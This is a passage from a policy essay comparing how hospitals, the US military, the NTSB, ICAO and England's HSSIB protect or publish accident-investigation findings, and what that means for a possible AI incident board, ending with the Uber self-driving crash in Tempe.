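The database accepts only AHRQ's standard forms, which many organisations do not use. Converting other reports costs money, and contributors get little back, because AHRQ mostly publishes broad trends such as the types of event reported. The forms also fit some accidents badly. In the 2019 survey, one organisation said that up to 80% of the events it received ended up under "other".

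Some hospitals also distrust HHS, which regulates and pays them, despite the legal safeguards. They told the inspectors they suspected HHS would use the database to punish them, although a contractor removes names first and neither AHRQ nor any other HHS agency can see the identifiable reports. State inspectors had also asked hospitals for protected material while checking compliance with Medicare's rules, which would make this suspicion easier to understand.

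In March 2025 HHS announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy. That September, with the merger still incomplete, the inspectors recommended clearer rules on data use, common definitions of harm and better technology. They suggested using AI to extract information from free-text reports, or letting hospitals run the same search on their own files and send in only the results. AHRQ accepted all the recommendations.

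AI incidents would be much harder to anonymize. A report of a patient's fall could come from any of several thousand hospitals, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A useful description of the Hugging Face break-in would have identified OpenAI to most informed readers, even without names. A national database of AI incidents designed this way would either reveal who was involved or leave out much of what other developers need to know.

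### Concealment and the hospitals' reply

Critics say hospitals use the Act to avoid answering for bad care. Experts at one patient advocacy group told the HHS OIG that hospitals may be reporting events to patient safety organisations to keep patients and families from finding out about them. The inspectors presented this as an allegation and said such conduct would defeat the purpose of the Act. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often it happens.

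The court cases give the critics some support, because they show hospitals claiming more protection than the courts would allow. Baptist Health tried to withhold both of its accounts of Jones's fall from her, including one that it needed to comply with state rules. UNC's chief medical officer swore that its safety evaluation system existed "anywhere UNC Hospitals conduct patient safety activity", a description broad enough to cover much of a hospital's internal paperwork. Bassett used the Act, without proof that it applied, against an employee who wanted a copy of his own warning. The cases don't prove that the hospitals created or moved documents to hide them.

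Patients have almost no part in the protected system. The Act gives them no role in an investigation, and most of the five patient safety organisations the inspectors interviewed did not accept reports from patients. The organisations were unsure whether the privilege would cover such reports. A patient who could describe what happened may therefore have no way to contribute to the analysis and no right to read it.

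Hospitals and doctors reply that the analysis would be less honest, or would not exist, if patients could use it in court. The American Medical Association's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* warns that disclosure in lawsuits could stifle the sharing of safety information. On this view, patients lose only analysis that would not exist without the protection, and they still have the chart, the witnesses and any reports the state requires. The Eleventh Circuit told Loux that she could question the people who had made the decisions, and that the fact that an error had occurred was never secret. It added that Congress had weighed the disadvantage to litigants when it passed the Act.

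The hospitals' argument is convincing for a root-cause analysis that a review team writes days or weeks later. The inspectors' surveys partly support it, since hospitals that doubt the privilege seem to share less with outside organisations. But the surveys covered hospitals' own decisions and did not test whether nurses and doctors speak more openly when the law protects them.

The argument is much weaker for a same-day report. Staff write these reports because their employer or the state tells them to, and the patient may have no other written account. Jones could not remember her fall, and her chart did not mention it. Under *Kitchen* she can question the caregiver who was with her, but the ruling came more than three and a half years after the fall. She got the incident report because a Kentucky regulation required hospitals to track incidents. In a state without such a rule, the hospital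 might have been able to withhold the report too.

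## The military's two boards for one accident

A nurse who reports a mistake under the patient safety statute may still face discipline for making it, and the injured patient has no right to the hospital's analysis. The US military tries to avoid both problems by investigating a serious aircraft accident twice. A safety investigation board looks for ways to prevent another accident, and can promise witnesses that the service will not use their statements to punish them. An accident investigation board then takes sworn testimony and writes a public report. The Air Force has run both kinds of inquiry for decades, and auditors, officers and members of Congress have found serious faults in each.

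### One crash, two boards

On 29 November 2023, an Air Force CV-22B Osprey crashed into the sea half a mile off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. The Osprey is a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. *Deadly Delay* (2024), a review of the public report by the consultancy Aerossurance, describes a catastrophic gearbox failure and a crew who kept flying, apparently because they underestimated the risk and were committed to finishing the flight.

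Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), the head of the major command that lost the aircraft normally appoints the safety board. For the Osprey, that command was Air Force Special Operations Command. A board has about thirty days, according to *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025), a summary by another command, Air Combat Command. Its members spend up to ten days collecting evidence and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks on findings and recommendations. They do not have to meet a demanding standard of proof, so they can recommend a repair when a cause is only probable.

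According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), the accident board cannot begin until the safety board has handed over everything that is not privileged and released its witnesses. If investigators suspect a crime, the criminal inquiry goes first. Nobody who advised the safety board may serve on the accident board. A member of the accident board who sees privileged material about the crash has to leave, although the board's lawyer and recorder can sometimes stay.

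Only the safety board's president and investigating officer, or their counterparts on the temporary board that first secures the evidence, can decide to promise a witness confidentiality. They may do so in aviation, space, nuclear and a few other kinds of investigation, but not usually after a road accident. They must first conclude that a particular witness is reluctant to speak openly, or that a contractor has an interest in keeping quiet, so they can't make the promise routinely. A witness who lies loses the protection for the whole statement.

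Suppose the safety board promises a mechanic confidentiality, and the mechanic says, "I saw the warning and cleared the aircraft to fly." The Air Force may not use that statement to reprimand the mechanic, block a promotion or decide a claim for damages. Service members who misuse it commit an offence under military law. This protection is much stronger than the one the hospital statute gives staff.

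But the accident board can ask the mechanic the same question under oath, and commanders can act on that answer. The board's president first tells each witness that the public may see the testimony and that the Air Force can use it "for any proper purpose". The witness can consult a lawyer and invoke the right against self-incrimination. The promise therefore protects the mechanic's statements to the safety board but doesn't rule out punishment for the mechanic's actions. After an F-15 crashed in Germany in May 1995, the Air Force put two mechanics on trial for negligent homicide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety* (1996).

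The safety board divides its report so that the accident board can use the facts without reading the confidential material:

| Material | Where the safety board puts it | What the accident board receives | What families and the public receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data, maintenance records, evidence from the wreckage | Part 1 | All of it | Most of it, except classified or otherwise restricted information |
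| Statements made without a promise | Part 1 | The statement, which the witness is asked to confirm under oath | The testimony, where the law allows release |
| Statements made under a promise | Part 2 | Nothing, but it can interview the witness afresh | Only what the witness tells the accident board |
| The safety board's analysis, causes and recommendations | Part 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| The accident board's opinion on the cause | Not included | It writes its own | The full opinion |

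A third part of the safety report contains the briefing for the commander who appointed the board.

In prominent cases, the president of the accident board briefs the families in person before the report becomes public. They receive a copy and hear what the board believes caused the crash. Members of Congress can then have their own briefing. The accident board also preserves evidence for lawsuits and discipline, but its members must destroy their notes and drafts once the commander approves the report. That approval means only that the report meets the legal requirements, so the commander need not agree with its opinion.

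Safety staff are allowed to read the approved accident report before its release, and some of them know what the safety board concluded. If the boards disagree, those staff are allowed to tell only the commander, not the accident board or the commander's lawyers. A family could therefore receive an explanation that the safety board had rejected and never learn that the boards disagreed.

### How the Army and Navy differ

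The Defense Department requires each service to hold separate safety and legal investigations after certain accidents, but lets the services decide how to organise them. The Army calls the legal one a "legal accident" investigation, and the Navy calls it a JAGMAN investigation, after the manual its lawyers use. A U.S. Air Force (2004) instruction written with the other services describes the same division and says the legal inquiry can take several forms.

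The services' safety boards differed more. Stewart (1997), in *USAF Aircraft Mishap Safety Investigation Boards*, a research paper by an Air Force major, compared the boards of the 1990s. The Army sent investigators from its central Safety Center to every aircraft accident in Class A, the most serious category. The Navy used officers from a squadron related to the one that had the accident, partly because many of its accidents happen at sea.

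Navy boards had to agree on their conclusions, and rated their confidence in each cause on a five-level scale. In the Air Force, the board president's view became the official report even if every other member disagreed, and they could only attach a "minority" report. The Navy also forbade anyone to brief senior commanders on a report before its release. In the Army, a panel at the Safety Center criticised the draft first. These were sensible ways to limit a commander's influence, but every investigator still belonged to the service that had lost the aircraft. The civilian National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the airlines it investigates, and its witnesses' statements are not privileged.

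### The military safety privilege

The promise of confidentiality would give witnesses little protection if a court could order the Air Force to break it. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the only survivor of a B-25 bomber crash sued the maker of the plane's propellers and subpoenaed the Air Force's investigation report. The Air Force argued that witnesses would stop speaking freely if it had to release what they said.

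The federal appeals court in Washington largely agreed. It protected statements that witnesses had made under a promise of confidentiality, and the conclusions investigators had drawn from them. But it held that the Air Force had to release what its mechanics found when they examined the wreckage, because disclosing those findings would not discourage future witnesses. Today's safety reports are divided into Part 1 and Part 2 in much the same way.

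The judges created this privilege without a statute, seven years before a trial court in the same city protected the hospital minutes in *Bredice*. The Air Force's privilege has lasted much better than the one for companies' self-criticism, partly because the Air Force could argue that disclosure would weaken national defence. Few private companies can make that argument. The Air Force's investigators had also promised confidentiality in advance, while most companies that claim the self-critical privilege only expect a report to stay private.

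Litigants then tried to get around *Machin* with the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. In 1973 an Air Force captain, Richard Hoover, was badly injured when he ejected from an F-106 after its engine failed. He sued companies responsible for his ejection equipment, including Weber Aircraft. The companies already had the record of the public inquiry and the factual part of the safety report, but they also wanted the confidential statements of Hoover and of the airman who had packed his parachute.

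In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Air Force could withhold the statements. The Freedom of Information Act exempts internal government documents that a litigant could not normally obtain through discovery, and *Machin* had put these statements in that category. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a company could use a public-records request to get what a judge would refuse it in a lawsuit. The privilege hurt the defendants in the injured man's lawsuit, who wanted to know whether he had told the safety board something that would help them.

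Congress set rules for the other board, the accident board, in section 2254 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The board must publish its opinion on the cause of the crash if the evidence is sufficient, and otherwise must describe the factors it thinks contributed. The services must also release some factual material early on request, unless this would harm the investigation or national security. But no party can use the board's opinion as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident, and the opinion does not count as an admission of liability.

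This is a use bar of the kind described earlier. A family suing the maker of an Osprey gearbox could read the accident board's opinion that the gearbox failed, but could not show it to a jury. The family would need its own expert to reach that conclusion from the flight data and wreckage. But it would have plenty of evidence to start from, since the board must publish the facts behind its opinion.

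The military also faces less liability than an AI developer would. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members and their families generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Machin and Hoover both sued manufacturers instead. An Air Force witness may fear a court-martial or the end of a flying career, but the Air Force itself rarely has to worry that a candid statement will lead its own crews to sue. A company's managers would have a stronger reason to influence what staff say, even if the law protected those statements.

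### What the services say they gain

The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025), an article in an Air Force safety magazine, gives the usual argument for the promise, which is that investigators need truthful accounts and people will give them if they can speak "without fear of repercussions". The Air Force's rules add that the promise gets important information to commanders faster. Speed is probably the easier benefit to accept, since a fault in one aircraft may be present in hundreds of others still flying.

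The evidence for greater candour is weaker. Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, cites a large improvement in safety. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Air Force had 2.8 Class A accidents per 100,000 flying hours in fiscal year 1975 and 1.44 in 1995. But the Air Force was already promising witnesses confidentiality at the time of *Machin*, so the promise alone cannot explain a fall that began later. The services also improved their training and kept better track of recommendations over those twenty years.

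In 1995 a review panel surveyed 600 Air Force personnel who had dealt with the accident prevention programme. Stewart reports that the vast majority believed investigators were collecting and considering all the relevant data. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that witnesses would have said less without the promise of confidentiality. A better test would compare interviews after aircraft accidents with interviews after vehicle accidents, where boards usually cannot offer confidentiality. That comparison would still be imperfect, because pilots and truck drivers may have different reasons to keep quiet.

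### Commanders who could rewrite a report

Three disasters in 1994 drew attention to how the Air Force investigated itself. An F-16 hit two transport aircraft at a base in North Carolina, killing 23 people. Two F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq. A B-52 crashed in Washington state while its crew performed unauthorised manoeuvres. Alan Diehl, a former civilian safety official at the Air Force Safety Center, then wrote to the Defense Secretary and Congress, alleging that a lack of independence and expertise had compromised as many as 30 crash investigations. In a passage from *Time* that Stewart quotes, Diehl accused commanders of "sabotaging the reports to please superiors, hide culpability, and avoid embarrassment".

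In June 1995, General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, gave a Blue Ribbon Panel on Aviation Safety 60 days to review the system. The panel concluded that the safety programme was organised soundly, but that too many service members, many of whom had served on a board, thought outside factors occasionally affected the boards' results. It wanted a guarantee that nobody in the chain of command could change a report.

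The old rules had made interference easy because the commander of a numbered air force, a level below the major commands, could choose a board from his own units and alter the wording of its report before release. William Beusse of GAO told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "no record would exist of the original". GAO and the panel confirmed this weakness in the procedure, but that did not confirm Diehl's charge about 30 particular crashes.

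The Air Force moved the power to appoint a board up to the head of the major command. That commander could accept the report, add comments or send the board back to investigate further, but could no longer edit the report. A representative of the Safety Center received a vote on each Class A board, and board presidents had to pass a training course.

The panel rejected a fully independent body modelled on the NTSB because it thought outsiders second-guessing commanders could harm combat readiness. Brigadier General Orin Godsey, then the Air Force's chief of safety, argued that commanders would take prevention more seriously if they appointed their own teams. He found it "really insulting" to suggest that a four-star general would cover up the cause of an accident.

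Godsey's first argument is reasonable, since the commander has to carry out many of the recommendations. But the second doesn't address the problem, which is that even an honest commander may prefer the explanation that reflects better on the command. Self-investigation caused this failure by giving an officer with a stake in the findings control over the text. Secrecy then made the failure hard to detect, because nobody outside could compare the board's wording with the commander's.

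### Changes after the board had finished

Once a commander had accepted the safety report, the Air Force Safety Center invited comments and wrote a "memorandum of final evaluation", which became the official position on the accident. Stewart compared the two documents for 82 Class A accidents between August 1993 and September 1996. Only five had identical findings, causes and recommendations. He counted 436 changes in all:

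| What the Safety Center changed | Added | Deleted | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 93 | 37 | 67 |
| Which findings counted as causes | 39 | 34 | – |
| Recommendations | 41 | 37 | 35 |

In the other 53 changes, the Safety Center reclassified responsibility for a cause or reordered the findings. In one case the board had clearly blamed a mechanical failure, but the final evaluation shifted the emphasis to pilot error. In another, the Safety Center rejected most of the findings because it thought the board had failed to identify the causes.

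Not every change weakened a report. The Safety Center often added a cause to show that the Air Force had known about a problem, such as a badly designed engine part, and had not fixed it. It also broadened recommendations to cover other aircraft. Stewart accepted that many changes looked justified, and said he could not judge them all because he had not taken part in the investigations. His sample also left out accidents whose files had no final evaluation.

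Stewart criticised the procedure more strongly. Organisations blamed in a report could comment on it, but the Safety Center did not consult the board's members about the changes. Giving the Safety Center's representative a vote did not seem to help, as Stewart still found 92 changes in the 16 most recent reports, slightly more per report than before.

Central review is reasonable in itself, because a small team working for a month will make mistakes and the Safety Center could see patterns across many crashes. But one part of the Air Force could replace another part's explanation without showing readers who had asked for the change. I would therefore put most of the blame on the Air Force investigating itself.

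Outsiders again could not notice this, because both versions were privileged. It took an Air Force officer with access to the files to compare them.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. An Air Force radar plane was supposed to be controlling the area. The Air Force published a long accident report that July. A court-martial later acquitted an officer from the radar plane's crew, and no court convicted anyone over the deaths.

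The safety inquiry seems to have stopped early. In a May 1996 reply to Swartz (1996) in *Karen Hultgreen's Mishap Report*, an online discussion of military aviation, Stephen Ryan wrote that the Air Force halted the inquiry after deciding to bring criminal charges. Ryan cited no document, so this is weak evidence, but his account is consistent with the Air Force's current rule that a criminal investigation takes priority until investigators have ruled out a crime.

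In *Operation Provide Comfort*, its 1997 review of the public inquiry, GAO found that the accident board had followed the Air Force's guidelines, but that the board's report did not discuss the F-15 pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to a senior officer on the radar plane. GAO also said it could not fully examine whether commanders had improperly influenced the disciplinary decisions, because the Defense Department would not let it interview some of the officers responsible.

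If Ryan was right, the safety inquiry ended because the Air Force put prosecution ahead of learning, not because of secrecy or self-investigation. A safety board might have been especially useful in this case, because the errors of several crews and commands had combined. The gaps that GAO described came instead from the military's control over its own public inquiry and over who could question its officers.

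Ryan also wrote that the Air Force used to treat cockpit recordings as privileged statements, and stopped after a crash in 1995 so that the public board could establish the cause. Accident boards now include written transcripts of relevant recordings in their reports. This change seems right, because a recording made during the flight is an original record that investigators can obtain without promising the crew anything.

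### The public report on an F-22 crash

Captain Jeffrey Haney died in Alaska on 16 November 2010, when his F-22 fighter crashed after a fault cut off the normal oxygen supply to his mask. The accident board blamed Haney for failing to pull out of a dive in time. It concluded that he had focused too narrowly on one problem, stopped checking his instruments properly and become disoriented.

In February 2013, the Defense Department's Inspector General assessed that report and found that its facts did not support the board's opinion to the required standard, then "clear and convincing" evidence. The board had not analysed in enough detail how Haney might have activated his emergency oxygen or how a lack of oxygen could have affected him. The Inspector General also thought the legal review before publication had been inadequate. The Air Force stood by the board's conclusion. Because the Inspector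 General did not offer another cause, the assessment shows that the board's reasoning was poor but does not show that Haney was blameless.

The disputed reasoning was in the public report, where critics could test it, so secrecy did not cause this failure. A more likely explanation is that the Air Force was investigating itself, and blaming a dead pilot was easier than blaming an expensive aircraft it was still flying. But the assessment did not establish that motive, and an independent board can also reason badly. The Air Force has since lowered the standard of proof, and under its 2019 rules a board need only find that a cause is more likely than not. That allows a board to be more open about probable causes, but it also makes a weakly supported opinion easier to defend.

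### The Osprey and access to safety reports

The Osprey that crashed off Yakushima belonged to a fleet with known gearbox problems. In *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Moldafsky (2026) says the public accident report found that the office managing the aircraft had not passed on the results of earlier gearbox risk assessments. This limited the services' chances to change their guidance and training. The accident board's investigation therefore covered organisational failures, which the agreed questions for METR's review of the Hugging Face incident largely excluded.

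The accident board was still an internal inquiry. Michael Conley, the general who led it, had become head of Air Force Special Operations Command by the time the Air Force released the report. That does not prove bias, and the report was fairly harsh. But the programme office it criticised answers to the Navy's aviation command, and a general may find it easier to criticise another organisation than his own.

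GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the services had not routinely shared accident and hazard reports with each other's Osprey units. They also held no joint conference on the aircraft's emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. The 28 unresolved Osprey-specific risks that GAO examined had a median age of about nine years. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the serious accident rates of the Marine Corps and the Air Force were 36% to 88% above their averages for the previous eight years.

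The Navy's aviation command reached a similar conclusion in its own review, released in December 2025. It found that the programme office had not promptly made the repairs needed to reduce known dangers and, in a passage quoted by Newsday, that "risks continue to accumulate". The Defense Department accepted GAO's five recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026.

The safety privilege probably explains little of this. The Air Force's rules let joint programme offices share privileged safety information with other military agencies working on the same aircraft, without asking permission. GAO pointed instead to unclear responsibilities, poor communication, shifting budgets and repairs that were hard to engineer. These are failures of a military that manages its own dangers, with no outside body able to make it fix them. More candid witnesses would not have helped much, because the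 programme office already knew about many of the risks.

The secrecy mattered more to Congress. *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon* (Copp, 2024) reported in June 2024 that lawmakers had not received further details they wanted about the gearboxes. The public accident report came out about two months later, but it could not include the safety board's analysis or recommendations. Lawmakers need to see a safety board's recommendations to know whether the service followed them.

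The dispute led to a compromise in the 2026 defence policy bill. Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pushed for a provision in an accompanying committee report. The provision gave the services until 1 April 2026 to send the Senate Armed Services Committee summaries of nearly three years of safety investigations.

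Summaries can leave out witnesses' statements, which would keep the investigators' promise to the witnesses. Removing names may not be enough, since the Air Force acknowledges in its own rules that some accidents are too well known to disguise. The summaries would also need to include each board's original recommendations beside the service's final position. Otherwise senators could not detect changes like those Stewart found, or tell whether a service had ignored a warning or rewritten it.

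## Public safety boards whose findings cannot be used in court

U.S. civil air crash investigators once kept their conclusions secret, as the Air Force's safety boards still do. Since 1934, federal law has required the civil investigators to publish what they think caused a fatal crash, and has barred people who sue over the crash from using that opinion as evidence. Investigators elsewhere have published their findings while giving witnesses much stronger protection.

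### How American crash reports became public

*Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018), an article by a Justice Department lawyer, traces the rule to a failed policy of secrecy. In 1926 Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate air crashes but let it decide what to publish. The department issued a few full reports that named the airline and the probable cause, then switched to tables of statistics after the industry complained. It could not subpoena witnesses, and officials argued that pilots would stop talking if their words became public. They also feared that passengers' lawyers would use the reports to win damages that could bankrupt young companies.

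In 1931 a Fokker F-10A crashed and killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Investigators issued contradictory explanations, then retracted them after finding a mechanical defect that every F-10A shared. The government took the planes out of passenger service without telling the public why. Three years later Congress required a public report on the probable cause of each fatal accident, gave the Commerce Department subpoena power and barred the use of the reports in court. Congress in effect dealt with reluctant pilots by compelling them to testify rather than by promising them confidentiality, and the bar on using reports in court mainly reassured the companies.

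### An NTSB inquiry, step by step

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) now investigates civil air crashes and many serious accidents on roads, railways and water. It cannot fine anyone or change a regulation. A major inquiry usually goes through these stages:

1. **Choosing the parties.** The lead investigator invites organisations that were involved in the accident and can lend technical staff, such as the airline and the engine maker. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and injured people and bereaved families cannot take part.
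2. **Gathering facts.** Groups led by NTSB staff examine wreckage and records, interview witnesses and write factual reports. The parties' experts work in these groups, but may not release investigative material without permission.
3. **Opening the docket.** The NTSB publishes the factual reports and supporting evidence, usually including interview transcripts. It may also hold a public hearing.
4. **Deciding the cause.** The parties can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis. The board, which has five seats filled by the president with the Senate's consent, votes on the findings and the probable cause.
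5. **Making recommendations.** The board can address these to companies, states or regulators. Nobody has to follow them, although the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days.

In the hypothetical case of the coding agent, a board like this could have asked why weeks of false alarms had gone uncorrected, whether or not the developer wanted it to. But the engineer's statement, "I saw the alert and let the run continue", would probably appear on a public website.

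### Conclusions and factual reports

The bar is now in section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The official text on govinfo forbids anyone to use any part of a board report on an accident in a civil action for damages. Federal appeals courts read the bar more narrowly in the 1960s, holding that judges should exclude the board's view of the probable cause but could admit its investigators' factual findings.

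The NTSB wrote the same distinction into its regulations. They define a "Board accident report" as one containing the board's determinations, including the probable cause. The regulations bar that report from court, but not an investigator's factual report. A family suing an engine maker can therefore show a jury the measurements from a broken part, but as with the Air Force's public reports, it needs its own expert on the cause.

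This was easy to apply while the NTSB issued separate documents. By about 2017 it had begun combining the facts and the probable cause of many aviation accidents in one "final report". In 2018, in the first aviation case on the new format, a judge in Louisiana struck out the whole report, including ten pages of facts. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a similar ruling in Washington state, where the court also struck the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on the report. An AI board could easily avoid this problem by publishing its facts and its conclusions separately.

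Judges have also stopped litigants from disguising the source of a board's findings. After a light aircraft crashed in Mississippi, the plaintiffs asked to keep the NTSB's conclusions in their complaint without naming the agency. The judge refused, remarking that "[p]assive voice may obscure who made the determination" but did not change where it came from.

The bar fails when lawyers forget to invoke it. Rosa found four recent cases in which a party used the NTSB's probable cause finding and nobody objected. In one, over a ruptured pipeline, a Mississippi court excluded an expert because the expert disagreed with the NTSB. The court used the board's opinion as the standard for judging other evidence, which is close to the opposite of what Congress intended.

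The statute also applies only to lawsuits for damages. It does not mention prosecutions, or suits in which a state seeks penalties and a court order, as California has done against OpenAI. If Congress used the same wording for an AI board, an injured user suing for damages could not use the board's conclusions, but a state attorney general might be able to.

### The balancing test in Annex 13

Most countries' air accident investigators work under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which protects the evidence as well as the conclusions. The country running the inquiry may not release witnesses' statements, cockpit recordings or investigators' analysis for purposes other than the investigation unless a designated authority, often a court, decides that the benefit of release outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. In a lawsuit or prosecution,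 the authority must first conclude that it cannot settle an important disputed fact without the record.

The *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) from ICAO, the UN agency that oversees the convention, calls this the "balancing test". It explains that people give some of the information voluntarily and might stop if it were used for purposes other than safety. The NTSB withholds cockpit audio and publishes only a transcript of the relevant parts, but it releases witness interviews much more freely than the Annex recommends.

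A British case shows how the test can treat recordings differently from statements. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham, killing 11 people, and the police asked for material from the air accident investigators. In *Chief Constable of Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport* (2016), the High Court released film from cameras in the cockpit. It refused to release what the pilot had told investigators, because releasing it would discourage other pilots from speaking. The jury at the pilot's trial saw the film and acquitted him in 2019.

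This division seems right, because the film, like the Air Force's cockpit recordings, was an original record. But when he spoke, the pilot could not have known how the judges would rule, so a balancing test gives a witness less certainty than the Air Force's promise.

### England's safe space for health investigations

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates incidents in England that may affect patient safety. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, it must publish its findings of fact, its analysis and any recommendations, but may not assess blame or liability. It cannot name a witness or anyone involved in the incident without their consent. Anyone who receives a recommendation must reply in writing by a deadline, saying what action they propose to take.

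HSSIB can enter hospitals, seize documents and order people to answer questions. It is a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give HSSIB misleading information. But people can withhold legally privileged documents and decline to give answers that might incriminate them.

The "safe space" is the rule that HSSIB and its staff may not disclose what they hold about an incident unless it is already lawfully public. Unlawful disclosure can be a crime. The main exceptions in the *Health and Care Act 2022* allow HSSIB to release material:

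- to outsiders who need it to help with an investigation;
- to investigate or prosecute offences against HSSIB's own rules, such as lying to it or leaking its files;
- to someone who can address a serious and continuing danger to patients or the public, and only as far as necessary;
- under an order from the High Court, which must find that the interests of justice outweigh any deterrent to future witnesses and any harm to safety improvement.

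HSSIB can also publish protected material in a report if the safety benefit outweighs those harms. Ministers can add exceptions by regulation, but not for a particular incident. This is a sensible precaution, since the pressure to disclose protected material would be greatest after a scandal.

A separate rule prevents the published report from being used as evidence in civil suits, criminal cases, employment tribunals and professional regulators' proceedings, unless the High Court makes an exception. This rule is wider than the NTSB's. In the invented case, a similar AI body could publish that an engineer had ignored the alert because earlier alarms were false, but it could not give the interview to the medical supplier or the employer. Both could still question the engineer themselves. HSSIB's *Sharing information* says that other organisations can similarly use their own powers to get a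 patient's original records.

Representatives of doctors and patients disagree about how strong the safe space should be. The government first planned to give coroners access to the protected material, and the Medical Defence Union, which defends doctors, campaigned to strengthen the safe space, according to MDU Journal's *safe spaces and the health services safety investigations body*. In HJA's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a claimant's lawyer objects that the Act puts a "cloak of secrecy" over the inquiry that excludes even patients. The objection has merit, but patients do get a public explanation, which the US patient safety statute does not guarantee. HSSIB must also try to involve patients and their families in its investigations.

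In May 2026 the government proposed to abolish HSSIB and move its work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and can prosecute hospitals. The health department (DHSC) argued in its fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) that this would reduce duplication and give recommendations more weight. The safe space would have continued inside a separate CQC unit. In a July debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), the minister, Karin Smyth, said that HSSIB's isolation had undermined its effectiveness. Caroline Johnson, for the opposition, asked how willing staff would be to speak if they were also, in effect, reporting to the regulator.

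The CQC also had doubts about merging with HSSIB. According to a news item on the website of Patient Safety Learning, a charity, one half of the merged body might go to court to obtain a safety report while the other half fought to prevent its disclosure. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reports that the CQC told MPs it had not found a way to resolve the conflict completely, and that it might face a risk to patients "on which we cannot take action".

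In October the government dropped its plan to transfer the functions of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), and on 22 October DHSC confirmed that its latest proposals preserve HSSIB's current legal status. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that patient safety managers had questioned whether staff would keep trusting the legal protection after a merger. The dispute suggests that an AI regulator with power to fine developers would be poorly suited to holding confidential interviews, even if the law separated its investigation and enforcement departments.

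HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, told MPs there was "no doubt" that the safe space improves safety, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. This is her opinion as someone who runs the system rather than a measured result.

### *Pierce County v. Guillen* and information that a law demands

Congress has also protected safety information that public authorities collect in order to obtain federal money. Under a programme from the 1970s, states could get funds to repair dangerous roads if they first surveyed them for hazards. The states worried that a list of known hazards would help people sue them. In 1987 Congress barred the surveys from being used as evidence. It later protected them from discovery too, and extended the protection to data that authorities had "collected" as well as compiled.

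In July 1996 Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a collision at a junction in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already asked for federal money to improve the junction and received approval three weeks after her death. Guillen asked for records of earlier accidents there, but the county refused. The state's highest court held that Congress had no power to protect such records in state courts.

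The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). It reasoned that Congress could regulate road safety under its power over interstate commerce, and could reasonably expect the privilege to produce more diligent surveys and franker discussion. The justices did not require proof that the privilege had done so. The ruling suggests that Congress could create an AI privilege that binds state courts too, if it tied the privilege to safety information about a product sold across the country.

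The Court also read the privilege narrowly. Claimants could still get an accident report from the sheriff who wrote it for ordinary police work, but the road department's copy was protected if the department had collected it for the federal programme. The Court said Congress did not want the programme to become an "effort-free tool in litigation", but had not meant to leave claimants worse off than they would have been without it. Unlike the sheriff, an AI developer would usually hold both the original log and the copy it sent to investigators, so an AI statute would have to say explicitly that the developer must still produce the original.

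| Arrangement | What the public can read | What investigators or authorities can withhold | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Facts, most interviews, probable cause and recommendations | Cockpit audio and unfinished work | Admit factual reports, but not the board's conclusions in a damages suit |
| Annex 13 | The final report | Statements, recordings and analysis | Release a record if the balancing test favours it |
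| HSSIB | A report without witnesses' names | Almost everything else it holds | Order release or admit the report, after weighing the harm to safety |
| US road safety data | Original accident reports, from the agency that made them | Surveys and copies collected for the federal programme | Enforce the privilege, without a balancing test |

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its conclusions 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

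The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements whenever the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

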